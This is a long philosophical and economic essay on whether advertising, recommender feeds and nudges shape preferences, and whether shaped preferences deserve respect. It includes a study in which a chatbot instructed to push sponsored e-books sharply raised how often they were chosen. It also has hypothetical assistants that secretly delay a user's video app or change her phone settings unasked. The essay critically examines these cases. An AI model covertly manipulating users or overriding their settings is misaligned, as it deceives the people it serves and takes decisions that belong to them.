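*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003) surveys a century of work on advertising. According to the *persuasive* account, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, advertising changes people's tastes. For example, it might lead a runner who didn't care which shoes she wore to want a particular brand, even though it is no better than the others. John Kenneth Galbraith relied on this account when he complained that producers create the wants they satisfy, a claim Friedrich Hayek disputed.

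On the *informative* account, which economists at Chicago championed from the 1960s, people learn from advertising that a product exists, what it costs and how good it is. Even an advertisement without facts can be informative, since a company that spends heavily on advertising a product presumably expects people to like it. On this account, Ruth already wanted comfortable shoes and has learned where to get them, much as MovieLens users learned which films they would enjoy.

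In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) proposed the third account, on which advertising is a *complement* to the product, as popcorn is to a film. Ruth has always liked to feel athletic, and the shoes make her feel more so once the advertisements have linked them with champions. In symbols, her satisfaction is *U*(*x*, *A*), where *x* is the number of pairs she buys and *A* is the advertising she has seen. A higher *A* makes an extra pair worth more to her without changing the function *U*, whereas on the persuasive account advertising replaces *U* with a different function.

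So only the persuasive account supports the premise that advertising shapes preferences. On the other two accounts, advertising changes what Ruth buys by changing what she knows or how much she benefits from the shoes.

On the complementary account, advertising can still harm people. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy think that many television and radio advertisements make people feel anxious, envious or guilty, which lowers their utility but still raises demand for the product. The programmes compensate viewers for sitting through them. Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, points out that an advertisement also counts as a complement if it works by making people discontented with what they already own, and he concludes that people would have to be paid to watch most advertising. Advertising could therefore make Ruth worse off without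 changing her tastes. That would support the remedy argument, which requires only harm, but not the shaped-preferences argument.

Sales figures alone can't distinguish between the three accounts, because all of them predict that more advertising sells more shoes. Measuring buyers' sensitivity to price helps a little, since persuasion should reduce it and information about prices should increase it. Economists have found both patterns in different industries, and Bagwell concludes that "no single view of advertising is valid in all settings".

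### Television advertising and brand loyalty

Economists measure the effect of advertising on sales as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. In the usual model, sales are proportional to advertising raised to the power of the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.01, doubling advertising multiplies sales by 2<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.007, so a shop that sold 1,000 pairs of shoes a week would sell 1,007.

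Real elasticities are not much larger than that. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated them for 288 established brands of packaged consumer goods, such as soft drinks, using weekly sales from more than 12,000 American stores between 2010 and 2014. Companies advertise most where and when they already expect to sell most, which makes the effect of advertising hard to isolate. But they buy as much as 80 percent of their television time well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week an advertisement runs in a particular city is partly a matter of chance, and the researchers used this variation. A simple comparison gave a median elasticity of 0.030, which fell to 0.014 once they allowed for differences between stores, seasons and months. A separate comparison of counties on either side of the border between two television markets gave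 almost the same figure.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Rise in sales if advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, median brand | 0.014 | 1.0% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Household experiments on established products, 1982–88 | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Averages from reviews of published studies | above 0.15 | above 11% |

The estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two thirds of the brands. The averages in earlier reviews may be higher partly because researchers and journals tend to publish striking results. Advertising may also have a stronger effect for new products than for these established ones, because people have more to learn about them.

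The amount that companies spend on advertising may not be good evidence that it is powerful. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that more than 80 percent of the brands they studied lost money on a typical week's advertising. They suggest that managers may misjudge its effects or fear for their careers if it turns out to be unprofitable.

Brand preferences can nevertheless last a long time. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) studied Americans who had moved between regions where different brands were popular. Someone who moves finds the same shelves, prices and current advertisements as her new neighbours, so if she still buys different brands, her past probably explains the difference. The paper found that brand preferences are highly persistent and account for 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares.

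This is better evidence of lasting preferences than anything in the studies of feeds, but it does not isolate the effect of advertising, because a person's past also includes what her parents bought and what the local shops stocked. Brand preference is also not what usually worries critics of advertising, since someone can be loyal to a coffee brand for forty years without wanting more coffee than anyone else.

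### Taking the advertisements away

Two experiments on Meta's platforms removed advertisements from some people's feeds but not others'. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Meta replaced all political advertisements with non-political ones for a randomly chosen part of each group. The other Facebook users saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

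Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. The estimates rule out effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations on favourability towards Trump, and larger than 0.043 on knowledge and polarisation. Part of the explanation is that only 26 percent of the presidential advertisements were meant to persuade, while 46 percent asked for donations, and they went mostly to the party's own supporters.

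Like the trials that switched off a feed, the experiment cannot detect opinions that people had already formed, and most voters have made up their minds by the last six weeks of a campaign. The result is also compatible with advertising that pays for itself. Allcott and colleagues note that, at the upper end of the uncertainty range, the extra donations alone would have exceeded the cost of the advertisements.

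The other experiment avoids part of this problem because it includes people whom Facebook has never shown advertisements in their newsfeeds. Since 2013, the platform has withheld them from a random 0.5 percent of users for as long as they have an account. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses this group to measure how much the advertisements bother people. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 users in thirteen countries between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and a random sample of those who accepted later received a real offer. The median user without advertisements would have left for $31.95, and the median user with them for $31.04. The difference was not significant, and the researchers would probably have detected a difference of $3.18. Users with advertisements spent 9.4 percent less time on the site.

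Five of the seven researchers work or used to work at Meta, which has an interest in the result. Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about preferences, because Facebook could have given people a taste for expensive kitchens without changing how much money they would accept to stay off Facebook. A researcher could study what people want more directly by asking the same two groups how much they care about money and possessions. But the group that saw no advertisements on Facebook would still have seen plenty on television, in the street and on other websites.

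### Advertisements written by AI

Most of these experiments predate advertising by generative AI, which can write a different message for each customer or recommend a product in conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google began showing advertisements in AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026.

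AI is good at getting people to respond to a message. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports two field studies in which the best AI-refined message outperformed the best human one, by 46.7 percent in a phone notification campaign and by 36.2 percent in an email campaign. The comparison favours AI somewhat, because the notification campaign had ten AI-refined messages and three human ones, and the best of ten will usually beat the best of three. But the AI-refined messages clustered near the top of the ranking.

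Personalisation seems to matter less than one might expect. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that AI-written advertisements based on personality were about as popular as human-written ones, with 51.1 percent of preferences against 48.9. When the AI used general principles of persuasion instead, people preferred its advertisements 59.1 percent of the time. People who like an advertisement do not necessarily buy the product, however. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found that AI-written titles for Google advertisements did not significantly change sales in field experiments at an online retailer.

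Recommendations in conversation have larger effects. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed people whose AI assistant had recommended a brand they had not recently looked at. Over the next week, 7.2 percent of them searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9 percent in similar earlier periods. Searches for rival brands that the assistant had not named rose by much less. The researchers did not assign the recommendations at random, so some of these people may already have been interested in the brand. They also did not observe purchases, and they work for a company that analyses consumers' use of AI assistants.

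Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, assigned people at random. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers each chose an e-book to keep, and the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Readers who used a search engine that put the sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4 percent of the time, hardly more than the 20 percent expected by chance. A chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised the share to 26.8 percent, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2 percent. The share was still 55.5 percent when the persuading chatbot came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label.

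The readers could then exchange their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. About a third of readers wanted to keep their book, and that share fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed the persuasion. The drop is modest compared with the share who had chosen a sponsored book, but it means that roughly one in seven of the readers who had wanted to keep their book changed their minds.

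An AI salesman can thus redirect a choice far more effectively than a television advertisement or a search ranking. But the readers were choosing between unfamiliar books while using the chatbot, and little was at stake. The experiments don't show whether the chatbot changed the readers' taste in books or only misled them about which book suited their taste.

### Small effects and a consumer culture

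Critics of advertising often have a larger effect in mind than any of these. They think a lifetime of advertisements teaches people to want more and newer things, whichever brand they buy. Small effects per campaign do not refute this, because each campaign could slightly raise demand for everything.

Suppose 200 companies each run a campaign, and each campaign raises spending on all 200 companies' products by 0.02 percent. No company would notice a 0.02 percent change in its own sales, but together the campaigns would raise spending by about 4 percent. Suppose instead that each campaign raises the company's own sales by 1 percent, entirely by taking sales from its rivals. Every company could measure its campaign's effect, but total spending would not change. Alfred Marshall called this kind of advertising "combative" a century ago. Shapiro and his co-authors estimated elasticities with competitors'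 advertising held constant, so their estimates cannot show whether the effect on total spending is closer to 4 percent or to zero.

Their method would also miss a slow change in culture. It assumes that an advertisement loses a tenth of its remaining influence each week, so more than half is gone after seven weeks, and it ignores anything left after a year. It also subtracts lasting differences between stores and nationwide changes over time. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a campaign, but if decades of advertising had made Americans more acquisitive, the method would subtract the evidence.

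An experiment that withholds advertisements from individuals has a different problem, because advertisements can also influence people through their friends. Ruth might see no advertisements for running shoes and still want a pair because all her friends have them, and her friends might have bought theirs because of the advertisements. The advertisements would then affect both groups in the experiment, and comparing the groups would not reveal that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their experiment measures only what happens when one person stops seeing advertisements on Facebook. If everyone stopped, the products on sale, their prices and the content of the site would also change.

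The ideal study would compare whole societies with and without advertising that were otherwise similar, but existing societies differ in too many other ways. Rich countries have more advertising than poor ones, but this is partly because people there have more money to spend, so the correlation does not show that advertising made them want to spend it. The measured effects of campaigns can't prove or disprove that advertising taught Ruth to want new shoes every year.

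## If some influence is unavoidable, does it matter whether it is designed?

The inevitability argument is that somebody has to decide how options appear, so they may as well decide for people's good. It requires only that the way options appear affects what people choose, which the evidence on recommender systems supports well. It does not depend on whether feeds and advertisements have changed what people want.

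### Carolyn's cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler named their fictional cafeteria director Carolyn in their book *Nudge*. In *The Cafeteria*, an excerpt from the book published by Thrive Global, she runs the food services of a large city's schools. In an invented experiment, she displays the same dishes differently in different schools and finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent, a figure that is also invented.

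Carolyn's options are those of the earlier cafeteria director, except that taking bribes from suppliers and maximising profits replace making customers obese. The book rules out the other options to defend making students best off. Bribery is corrupt, and profit is a poor aim for a school district if it makes children less healthy. Random ordering would give children at some schools a worse diet than those at others. Carolyn also cannot reproduce what students would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the layout.

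Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, apply the same reasoning to pensions. An employer has to decide what happens to a new employee who never returns the enrolment form. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent when employees joined automatically unless they opted out. Thaler and Sunstein argue that there is nothing natural about a default contribution of zero, and that neither rule interferes more than the other. They consider requiring everyone to choose to be another design that influences the outcome. It leads to more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than an opt-out rule, and it forces a decision on employees who would rather not make one. They conclude that opposition to paternalism is, in an important respect, "incoherent".

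### What is inevitable and what is not

This conclusion combines several claims. Kelly, in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, accepts that planners cannot avoid influencing what people choose, but denies that they have to be paternalists. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a policy is paternalistic only if it attempts to make choosers better off. If Carolyn took bribes, she would influence the students without attempting to make them better off. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, quote the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who similarly says that a government isn't acting paternalistically if it designs choice environments without trying to improve anyone's welfare.

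Kelly rejects even the weaker claim that a *decent* planner will end up a paternalist. In Kelly's example, the director of an Ohio cafeteria must pick one dish to feature at the front of the line, either mixed greens with Chilean sea bass or a farm-fresh egg salad. The fish is healthier for her customers, but transporting it so far harms the environment. A paternalist would feature the fish, while a utilitarian, who counts everyone's interests, would feature the egg salad if its environmental benefit outweighed the fish's health benefit. Research on framing can help the director predict what customers will do in each case, but not decide which result to prefer.

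Whether *nudging* is inevitable depends on the definition. Kelly grants that it is, if a nudge is any feature of the environment that predictably alters choices and leaves the options open. Ivanković and Moles use a narrower definition, on which a nudge must also aim to benefit the chooser. On their definition, Carolyn isn't nudging if she arranges the food for profit, or if she puts the desserts so far away that fetching one is a real burden. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, define a nudge as an intervention intended to steer people, which planners can sometimes avoid by not having that intention.

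Barton and Grüne-Yanoff add that a choice environment can sometimes be neutral, and give the framing of information as an example. Patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive five years later than when they hear that 10 percent are dead. A doctor can give both figures, but the cafeteria has no equivalent because only one dish can come first. Critics of nudging generally accept that such environments influence people whatever anyone does, but they object to influencing people on purpose.

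### Chance influence and deliberate influence

Hausman and Welch, who called nudging "alarmingly intrusive", agree that the position of the dishes would affect some of Carolyn's students however the dishes got there. But they think it still matters whether someone put them there to influence the students. In a passage Collins reproduces, they write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when chance would have influenced people just as strongly.

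Suppose the carrots are at eye level because they didn't fit anywhere else. Students eat more carrots, but not because anyone thinks they should. If Carolyn puts the carrots there because she thinks students need more vegetables, they eat the same lunch, but it now depends on her opinion. If she decided next month that they need more protein, their lunches would change.

Hausman and Welch concede that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid shaping it. They also distinguish nudges that distort people's decisions more than the unarranged environment would, as an effective subliminal message might, from nudges that don't. And they think cooling-off periods help people to choose rationally, because they counteract hasty decisions without favouring any option. Their objection is therefore strongest where the planner could have avoided influencing the choice. Hansen and Jespersen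 (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, similarly argue that policy-makers who intervene to change behaviour take on responsibilities by doing so. Sunstein and Thaler are therefore wrong to call opposition to nudging a "literal nonstarter".

Some defenders of nudging accept that planners can often avoid influencing people deliberately, but see nothing wrong with deliberate influence. *Expanding the Nudge* (Grill, 2014) gives the example of a city that could choose a park's design by cost and beauty alone, even if it foresaw that a Zen garden would inspire meditation and an open lawn would inspire sport. But Grill thinks the city may also choose a design for its effects on behaviour, just as someone may pick the more effective of two warning signs for a power station or paint litter bins yellow so that people will use them.

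Both examples differ somewhat from the disputed case, in which Carolyn's carrots are at eye level for the students' own good and their position gives the students no reason to eat them. The sign gives people a reason to keep out, and the bins mainly benefit everyone else in the park.

*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) argues that planners may consider which choices they promote because they will contribute to people's choices in any case. On this view, a shopkeeper who moves the cigarettes out of sight is deciding what part she will play in her customers' smoking, and that decision is often hers to make. This argument suits a reluctant participant like the shopkeeper better than a planner who sets out to change other people's habits.

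### The expert who cannot stand aside

Ivanković and Moles answer Hausman and Welch by describing a planner who can't leave the outcome to chance. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages only one cafeteria and has a fairly good idea of what her customers will eat under every arrangement open to her, including the existing one. A customer who has read about how such arrangements influence choices complains that she is manipulating him. She replies that she had to pick some arrangement, and that she would have known the effects of any she picked.

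1. Carolyn has to leave the food in some arrangement, even if it is only the existing one.
2. She can reliably predict what customers will tend to choose under each arrangement.
3. Whichever arrangement she picks, she therefore controls its effects on their choices.
4. So it makes little moral difference whether she rearranges the food or leaves it alone.

The third step relies on a distinction between two kinds of control. Anyone in charge of a cafeteria controls where the food goes, but only someone who can predict what customers will do controls the effect on their choices. Ivanković and Moles think critics of nudging worry about control over effects. They contrast Carolyn with Naïve Bill, who has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of just one arrangement. If Bill tries it on his customers, they have a legitimate complaint, because he, unlike Carolyn, could have arranged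 the food without knowing how he was influencing them.

It seems odd that a customer should have less to complain about when the manager knows *more* about how to influence him. Ivanković and Moles reply that Carolyn still has to answer for which arrangement she picks, but not for having picked one. They also limit the argument to managers who can predict the effects of every arrangement. It doesn't cover Bridget, who can predict the effects of only some and could still pick one whose effects she doesn't know.

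The threshold for being in Carolyn's position is fairly low. A manager needs a good record of predicting which dishes will gain and which will lose, but she can make occasional mistakes, and she only has to predict what customers will do as a group. Casino designers, for example, know that most gamblers will lose money, though they can't predict when any particular gambler will stop. Having few options also makes prediction easier. A prison warden who has only soothing green paint and rousing red paint, and knows what each does to the inmates, is in Carolyn's position without being an expert.

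The argument doesn't settle what Carolyn should aim for. Ivanković and Moles imagine two school cafeterias. In one, an expert has promoted healthy foods that students would probably have overlooked. In the other, nobody has arranged anything with behaviour in mind. The argument establishes only that the second is no better for being undesigned. Carolyn could still favour the students' health, the lowest costs to them or the most natural order, and the argument doesn't rule out profit.

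Thaler and Sunstein therefore need a separate defence of welfare as the aim, and it has to answer the knowledge objection. Grill reaches a similar position through a different argument. On Grill's view, if a planner can change an environment without giving anything up, leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it, but the planner may pursue only aims that are legitimately her concern.

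### Does prediction remove the difference?

Ivanković and Moles continue the story to test whether leaving things alone is any better than rearranging them. The customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behavioural science, happen to arrange the food almost as she had. Carolyn's successor, James, is as expert as she was. He sees what effect the arrangement will have and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has exactly as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn.

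This seems right, but partly because James likes the effects. Suppose he left the food where it was only because moving it would take all morning. Then his customers' lunches would not depend on what he thought they should eat, and Hausman and Welch could say that he was not imposing anything on them.

Ivanković and Moles would answer that foreseeing an effect is close enough to intending it when the prediction is reliable. In one of their examples, a manager can display iron-supplemented food prominently. This would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. She would be answerable for the harm even if she didn't intend it, and just as answerable if the food was already there when she arrived and she didn't move it. They also cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people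 often regarded a harmful side effect as intentional if the person responsible had foreseen it.

Both pieces of support concern harm. Ivanković and Moles acknowledge in a footnote that people in such experiments usually don't regard foreseen *benefits* as intended. Benevolent steering is supposed to produce benefits, so the experiments give little reason to treat foreseeing its effects like intending them. Being answerable for a harm also differs from imposing one's will. The manager could deal with the danger by moving the iron-supplemented food somewhere less prominent, then order everything else by cost. She would know roughly what people would eat as a result, but she wouldn't have decided what anyone ought to eat.

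An expert can't excuse a bad arrangement on the grounds that she found it that way, but her reasons for choosing an arrangement may still matter, though how much is a separate question. If Carolyn knew that one layout would make hundreds of children healthier with no drawbacks, ordering the food by price just to keep her own opinions out of it would be a strange way to show respect.

Ivanković and Moles argue that designed environments do not always influence people more strongly than undesigned ones, though a critic might also suspect that they do. If customers want a balanced diet but the old layout constantly tempts them with desserts, a new layout may influence them less strongly.

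### Drawing lots and removing the expert

A planner who doesn't want to control anyone could choose the arrangement at random. Ivanković and Moles quote the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, who holds that a random layout puts no one under another person's control. But randomising raises considerable practical difficulties. Thaler and Sunstein (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, ask whether it makes sense to scatter the ingredients of a salad bar along the line, or to separate the hamburgers from the buns. Ivanković and Moles find it hard to say what randomising a park would involve. They add that a random layout might endanger the customers with haemochromatosis, so somebody needs the power to veto it. They then ask why a planner who may rule out harmful layouts shouldn't also rule out useless ones.

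One answer is that the size of the veto matters. Suppose there are twenty possible layouts, and the manager strikes out two dangerous ones before drawing lots. Her views about food then rule out only those two. If she strikes out every layout except the one she thinks best, her views determine which layout customers get. A narrow veto gives her much less control, but that may not be worth losing a better layout.

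The cafeteria could instead refuse to employ people like Carolyn. Grill doubts that such measures would work for long, because knowledge of behavioural science is spreading and it is hard to check whether designers who have that knowledge are ignoring it. Ivanković and Moles agree, and add that if some expertise is unavoidable, customers are better off with someone like Carolyn than someone like Bill. But they concede that cafeterias and other institutions can sometimes do without a choice architect, and that their argument matters most when they can't.

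### What a ranking system has to do

Ivanković and Moles mention AI only in a footnote, as something that might eliminate choice architects in the distant future. Software already orders the items in a feed without anyone deciding each case. But people still choose what the software optimises, and that makes them choice architects.

The inevitability argument applies well to such systems. Grill lists search algorithms among the designed things that push people towards some behaviour whatever the designer intends, and Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, makes the same point about websites. A search engine has to put some result first, and an assistant has to respond to a question somehow, even if only by declining to answer.

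The companies that run these systems can also know far more about the effects than a cafeteria manager does. They can try two rankings on a million users and compare the results. The Netflix team's model predicted quite accurately how a change in recommendations would shift viewing. As prediction improves, a company has less excuse for claiming not to know what its ranking does. X could more easily present its choice of a default feed as a technical matter before a published trial measured some of the political effects of switching the algorithm on.

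But a company that can predict what people will watch next week may have no idea how its ranking will affect what they value in ten years. It would then be in Carolyn's position when it influences viewing, but in Bill's position, or a worse one, when it influences values. The argument from prediction covers only the effects the company can predict. If the company tried out a technique for changing people's values because of one promising result, its users would have the same complaint as Bill's customers.

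Some alternatives that looked silly in a cafeteria are easier for software. A feed can shuffle its items, though this would probably reduce engagement. It can also show posts in chronological order, which requires no predictions about anyone. Designers can also leave predicted effects on people's wants out of what a system optimises, and it is easier to check that they have done this than to check whether a human expert has ignored those effects.

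A recommender can shift users' preferences even when nobody has made that its goal, as in the simulations by Carroll and his co-authors. Any ranking may change what people want to some extent, but designers don't have to aim at such a change, and they can look for a ranking that causes less of it. Ivanković and Moles's argument is compatible with this because it does not favour influence in any particular direction.

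The need to choose an arrangement also doesn't justify keeping it secret. Carolyn has to put the carrots somewhere, but she can put up a sign explaining why they are at eye level. Ivanković and Moles describe a student, Jeff, who reads such signs for several days and then, with exams coming up, stops noticing them, so the layout influences what he eats again. A sign still lets students who object to Carolyn's influence say so, even if it doesn't end that influence. Ruth's assistant could likewise have told her what it was doing and still dimmed the screen.

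The argument applies better to the clips than to the screen and the notifications. When Ruth asked for something to watch, the assistant had to put some clip at the top of the list, and it could probably predict that quiet clips would help her to sleep. The screen and the notifications already had settings before the assistant changed them. If Ruth had chosen those settings, leaving them alone would have meant following her decision. If they were only the manufacturer's defaults, the case for leaving them alone is weaker. Carolyn can't follow her customers' decision in this way, because they never arranged the food.

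The company could reply that doing nothing is also a choice, and that the assistant would have controlled Ruth's bedtime either way because it could predict that she would stay up late if it left the settings alone. But if prediction were enough, a neighbour who saw Ruth's light on every night would control her bedtime by not knocking on the door. Ivanković and Moles also require control over the choice environment, and Grill requires a right to shape it. The assistant had that control because it could change the phone's settings, but it doesn't follow that the company had a right to use it to decide when Ruth should go to bed, or to volunteer help with a problem she hadn't raised.

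The assistant could also have asked Ruth. Thaler and Sunstein warn that people often find choosing a nuisance and would prefer a good default, which is true of most software settings. But they see the appeal of asking when people care about the answer. Illinois required drivers renewing their licences to say whether they wanted to be organ donors, and 60 percent signed up, compared with a national average of 38 percent. An assistant that already exchanges messages with Ruth could ask her about bedtimes once, with almost no effort from either of them. The wording of the question would influence her answer somewhat, but she would at least know there was a decision to make.

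## Do preferences shaped by algorithms have less claim to respect?

If the assistant had asked Ruth about bedtimes, she would have answered after years of watching the video feed. According to the shaped-preferences argument, her answer would have had less claim to respect because the feed had helped produce it. Two economists had much the same dispute about consumer goods in the mid-twentieth century.

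### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a person's wants cannot be urgent unless they are "original with himself". He imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Anyone who found him the shirts would be doing him a service. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and every shirt stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith objected to defending production on the ground that it satisfies wants when it also creates them. He did not object to wants just because their origins were odd or even immoral.

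Galbraith thought production creates wants, both through advertising and because people want what they see their neighbours own. He called this the Dependence Effect. If it is widespread, a society that produces more may be no better off, because people's wants have grown along with their possessions. Galbraith compared the economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor is filling them by knocking people over with his car. The same reasoning applies to a video feed. If watching clips creates an appetite for clips, the company can't cite the hours people spend watching as proof that the feed serves them.

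Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepted that other people create most of our wants but denied that this shows anything about how important those wants are. If an outside origin made a want unimportant, nearly all of culture would be unimportant. Our innate wants are probably only food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest from seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, Hayek got his own taste for Jane Austen from others, and schools try to give children a taste for reading.

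This is a good objection, and Galbraith can't escape it by saying he meant only wants created by the process that satisfies them, because novels create an appetite for novels. He can still make the narrower claim that demand created by a product doesn't by itself justify the product, so its defenders have to show that people are better off for having acquired the taste. Most people would say readers of Austen are better off. Whether viewers of short clips are depends on what the clips do for them, and knowing where the taste came from doesn't settle that.

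Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with many others and because consumers learn from one another as well as from advertisements. A personalised feed challenges this argument more than a shop window does, because one company selects much of what a user sees in an evening, including which other people she sees, and adjusts the selection to her reactions. Still, the shifts in attitude that researchers have measured fall far short of determining what anyone wants.

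Galbraith wanted less private consumption and more public services, and Hayek accused him of using a claim about the origin of wants to justify coercing people into spending on "those purposes of which he approves". The argument that preferences shaped by algorithms deserve less respect has the same gap. Its defenders conclude from a preference's origin that someone else may change it. To support that conclusion, they need a way to tell a corrupted preference from an ordinary acquired one, and a reason why they should be the ones to correct it.

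### When is a preference a person's own?

Hannah, another invented user, used to read a novel most weeks. Two years ago she installed a short-video app, and now, even with a free evening and a good novel beside her, she would rather watch clips. Suppose the feed caused a lasting change in what she wants, although experiments on recommender systems have not shown that feeds do this. Her AI assistant infers from her old library records that she was happier as a reader. Without telling her, it starts delaying the video app by a few seconds and opening her novel at the page where she stopped.

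The best-known test of whether Hannah's preference is her own comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Wanting to watch a clip is a first-order desire, and a desire about one's desires is a second-order desire. Someone who wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act has a *second-order volition*. Frankfurt says, in a passage reproduced in notes from Pomona College, that a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". His unwilling addict takes a drug even though he doesn't want his desire for it to move him to act, so his will is not free. A *wanton*'s will is not free either, because he has no second-order volitions for it to conform to.

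If Hannah wishes she still wanted to read, and is disgusted with herself when she reaches for the phone, her preference for clips resembles the addict's desire. If she is relieved to have stopped reading novels she only half enjoyed, the preference is hers, however much the feed shaped it. If she has never thought about it, she is like the wanton in this one respect, and Frankfurt's test gives no reason to favour the books over the clips.

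The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sets out the main objections. One is that it is unclear what identifying with a desire requires. If acknowledging the desire is enough, addicts identify with theirs. If approval is required, nobody is autonomous with respect to the traits she dislikes in herself, though many of these are authentically hers. The objection that matters more for Hannah is that whatever distorted her desires may also have distorted her opinion of them. She could be content not to read after months of clips joking about unread classics, or ashamed of it after months of clips by enthusiastic book reviewers. One could check her second-order desire against a third-order one, but that would need checking too.

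The philosopher John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, looks at how the person came to have the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
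2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Hannah never watched her taste change, so the question is what she would have done if someone had shown her, month by month, that the app ranked clips by how long they would hold her attention and that she was opening her novels less and less. Her preference for clips would be her own if she would not have minded, perhaps because she was having a hard year at work and wanted something undemanding, but not if she would have deleted the app. If she would have let things continue only because the clips left her too tired to think about it, she would fail the second condition.

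Hannah's answer may also depend on when she gives it. Two years ago, as a keen reader, she might have been horrified to see how she now spends her evenings, but today she might look back and think that things have turned out fine. In later work, Christman puts the question to the present person, who must not feel alienated from the preference when she reflects on how she came to have it. By that standard, a preference that Hannah would once have fought can now count as her own.

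### Persuasive advertising

The same disagreement appears in the ethics of persuasive advertising, which works on people's desires instead of giving them facts. Robert Arrington defended much of it in 1982, on grounds close to Frankfurt's. He argued that a desire caused by an advertisement is still autonomous if the buyer is content to have it and act on it. Roger Crisp objected in 1987 that choosing involves weighing reasons, and that persuasive advertising removes the conditions for doing so. *Market nudges and autonomy* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2023) cites Crisp's article as an early warning and lists techniques that fit his description, such as framing, priming and the bandwagon effect.

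Timothy Aylsworth thinks the usual objection to manipulation rules out too much. An exercise app can bring people back with the same psychological rewards that social media companies use. These rewards give the user no reason to exercise, but she may accept them on reflection, because she wants to exercise and doesn't mind the method. Aylsworth applies Christman's conditions and concludes that a manipulated desire can be autonomous if the person accepts, or would accept, the process that produced it. Crisp himself left some room for this, since he thought people could consent to a skilful actor working on their emotions.

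In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers who had wanted to keep their book still wanted to after learning of the chatbot's persuasion. But a book is a small matter, and people might react more strongly if they learned that a company had changed how they spend their evenings.

If Aylsworth is right, an algorithmically produced preference loses its standing when the person would reject the way the algorithm produced it, not just because an algorithm did. This does little to justify paternalism by Hannah's assistant, because the assistant's own methods have to pass the same test. Aylsworth says explicitly that he doesn't intend to license paternalistic manipulation of desires.

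### Sour grapes and surroundings

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about *adaptive* preferences, which people adjust, without noticing, to what they can get. The fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one has, and from changing one's mind through experience. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option returns. If the fox would eat the grapes once someone lowered the branch, he hadn't decided they were sour because he had learned something about their taste.

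Hannah may resemble the fox even though she can still get books. Suppose that after two years of clips she can't concentrate for more than a few pages, and has concluded that novels are boring. Absorbed reading is now out of her reach, so she calls novels boring, as the fox called the grapes sour. A fortnight in a cottage with no signal would provide some evidence. If her concentration and her appetite for novels came back together, her preference for clips was probably adaptive. If she read happily for two weeks and then returned to the clips with a clear head, she would have compared the two, and it would be odd to give her preference less weight than that of someone who has tried only one.

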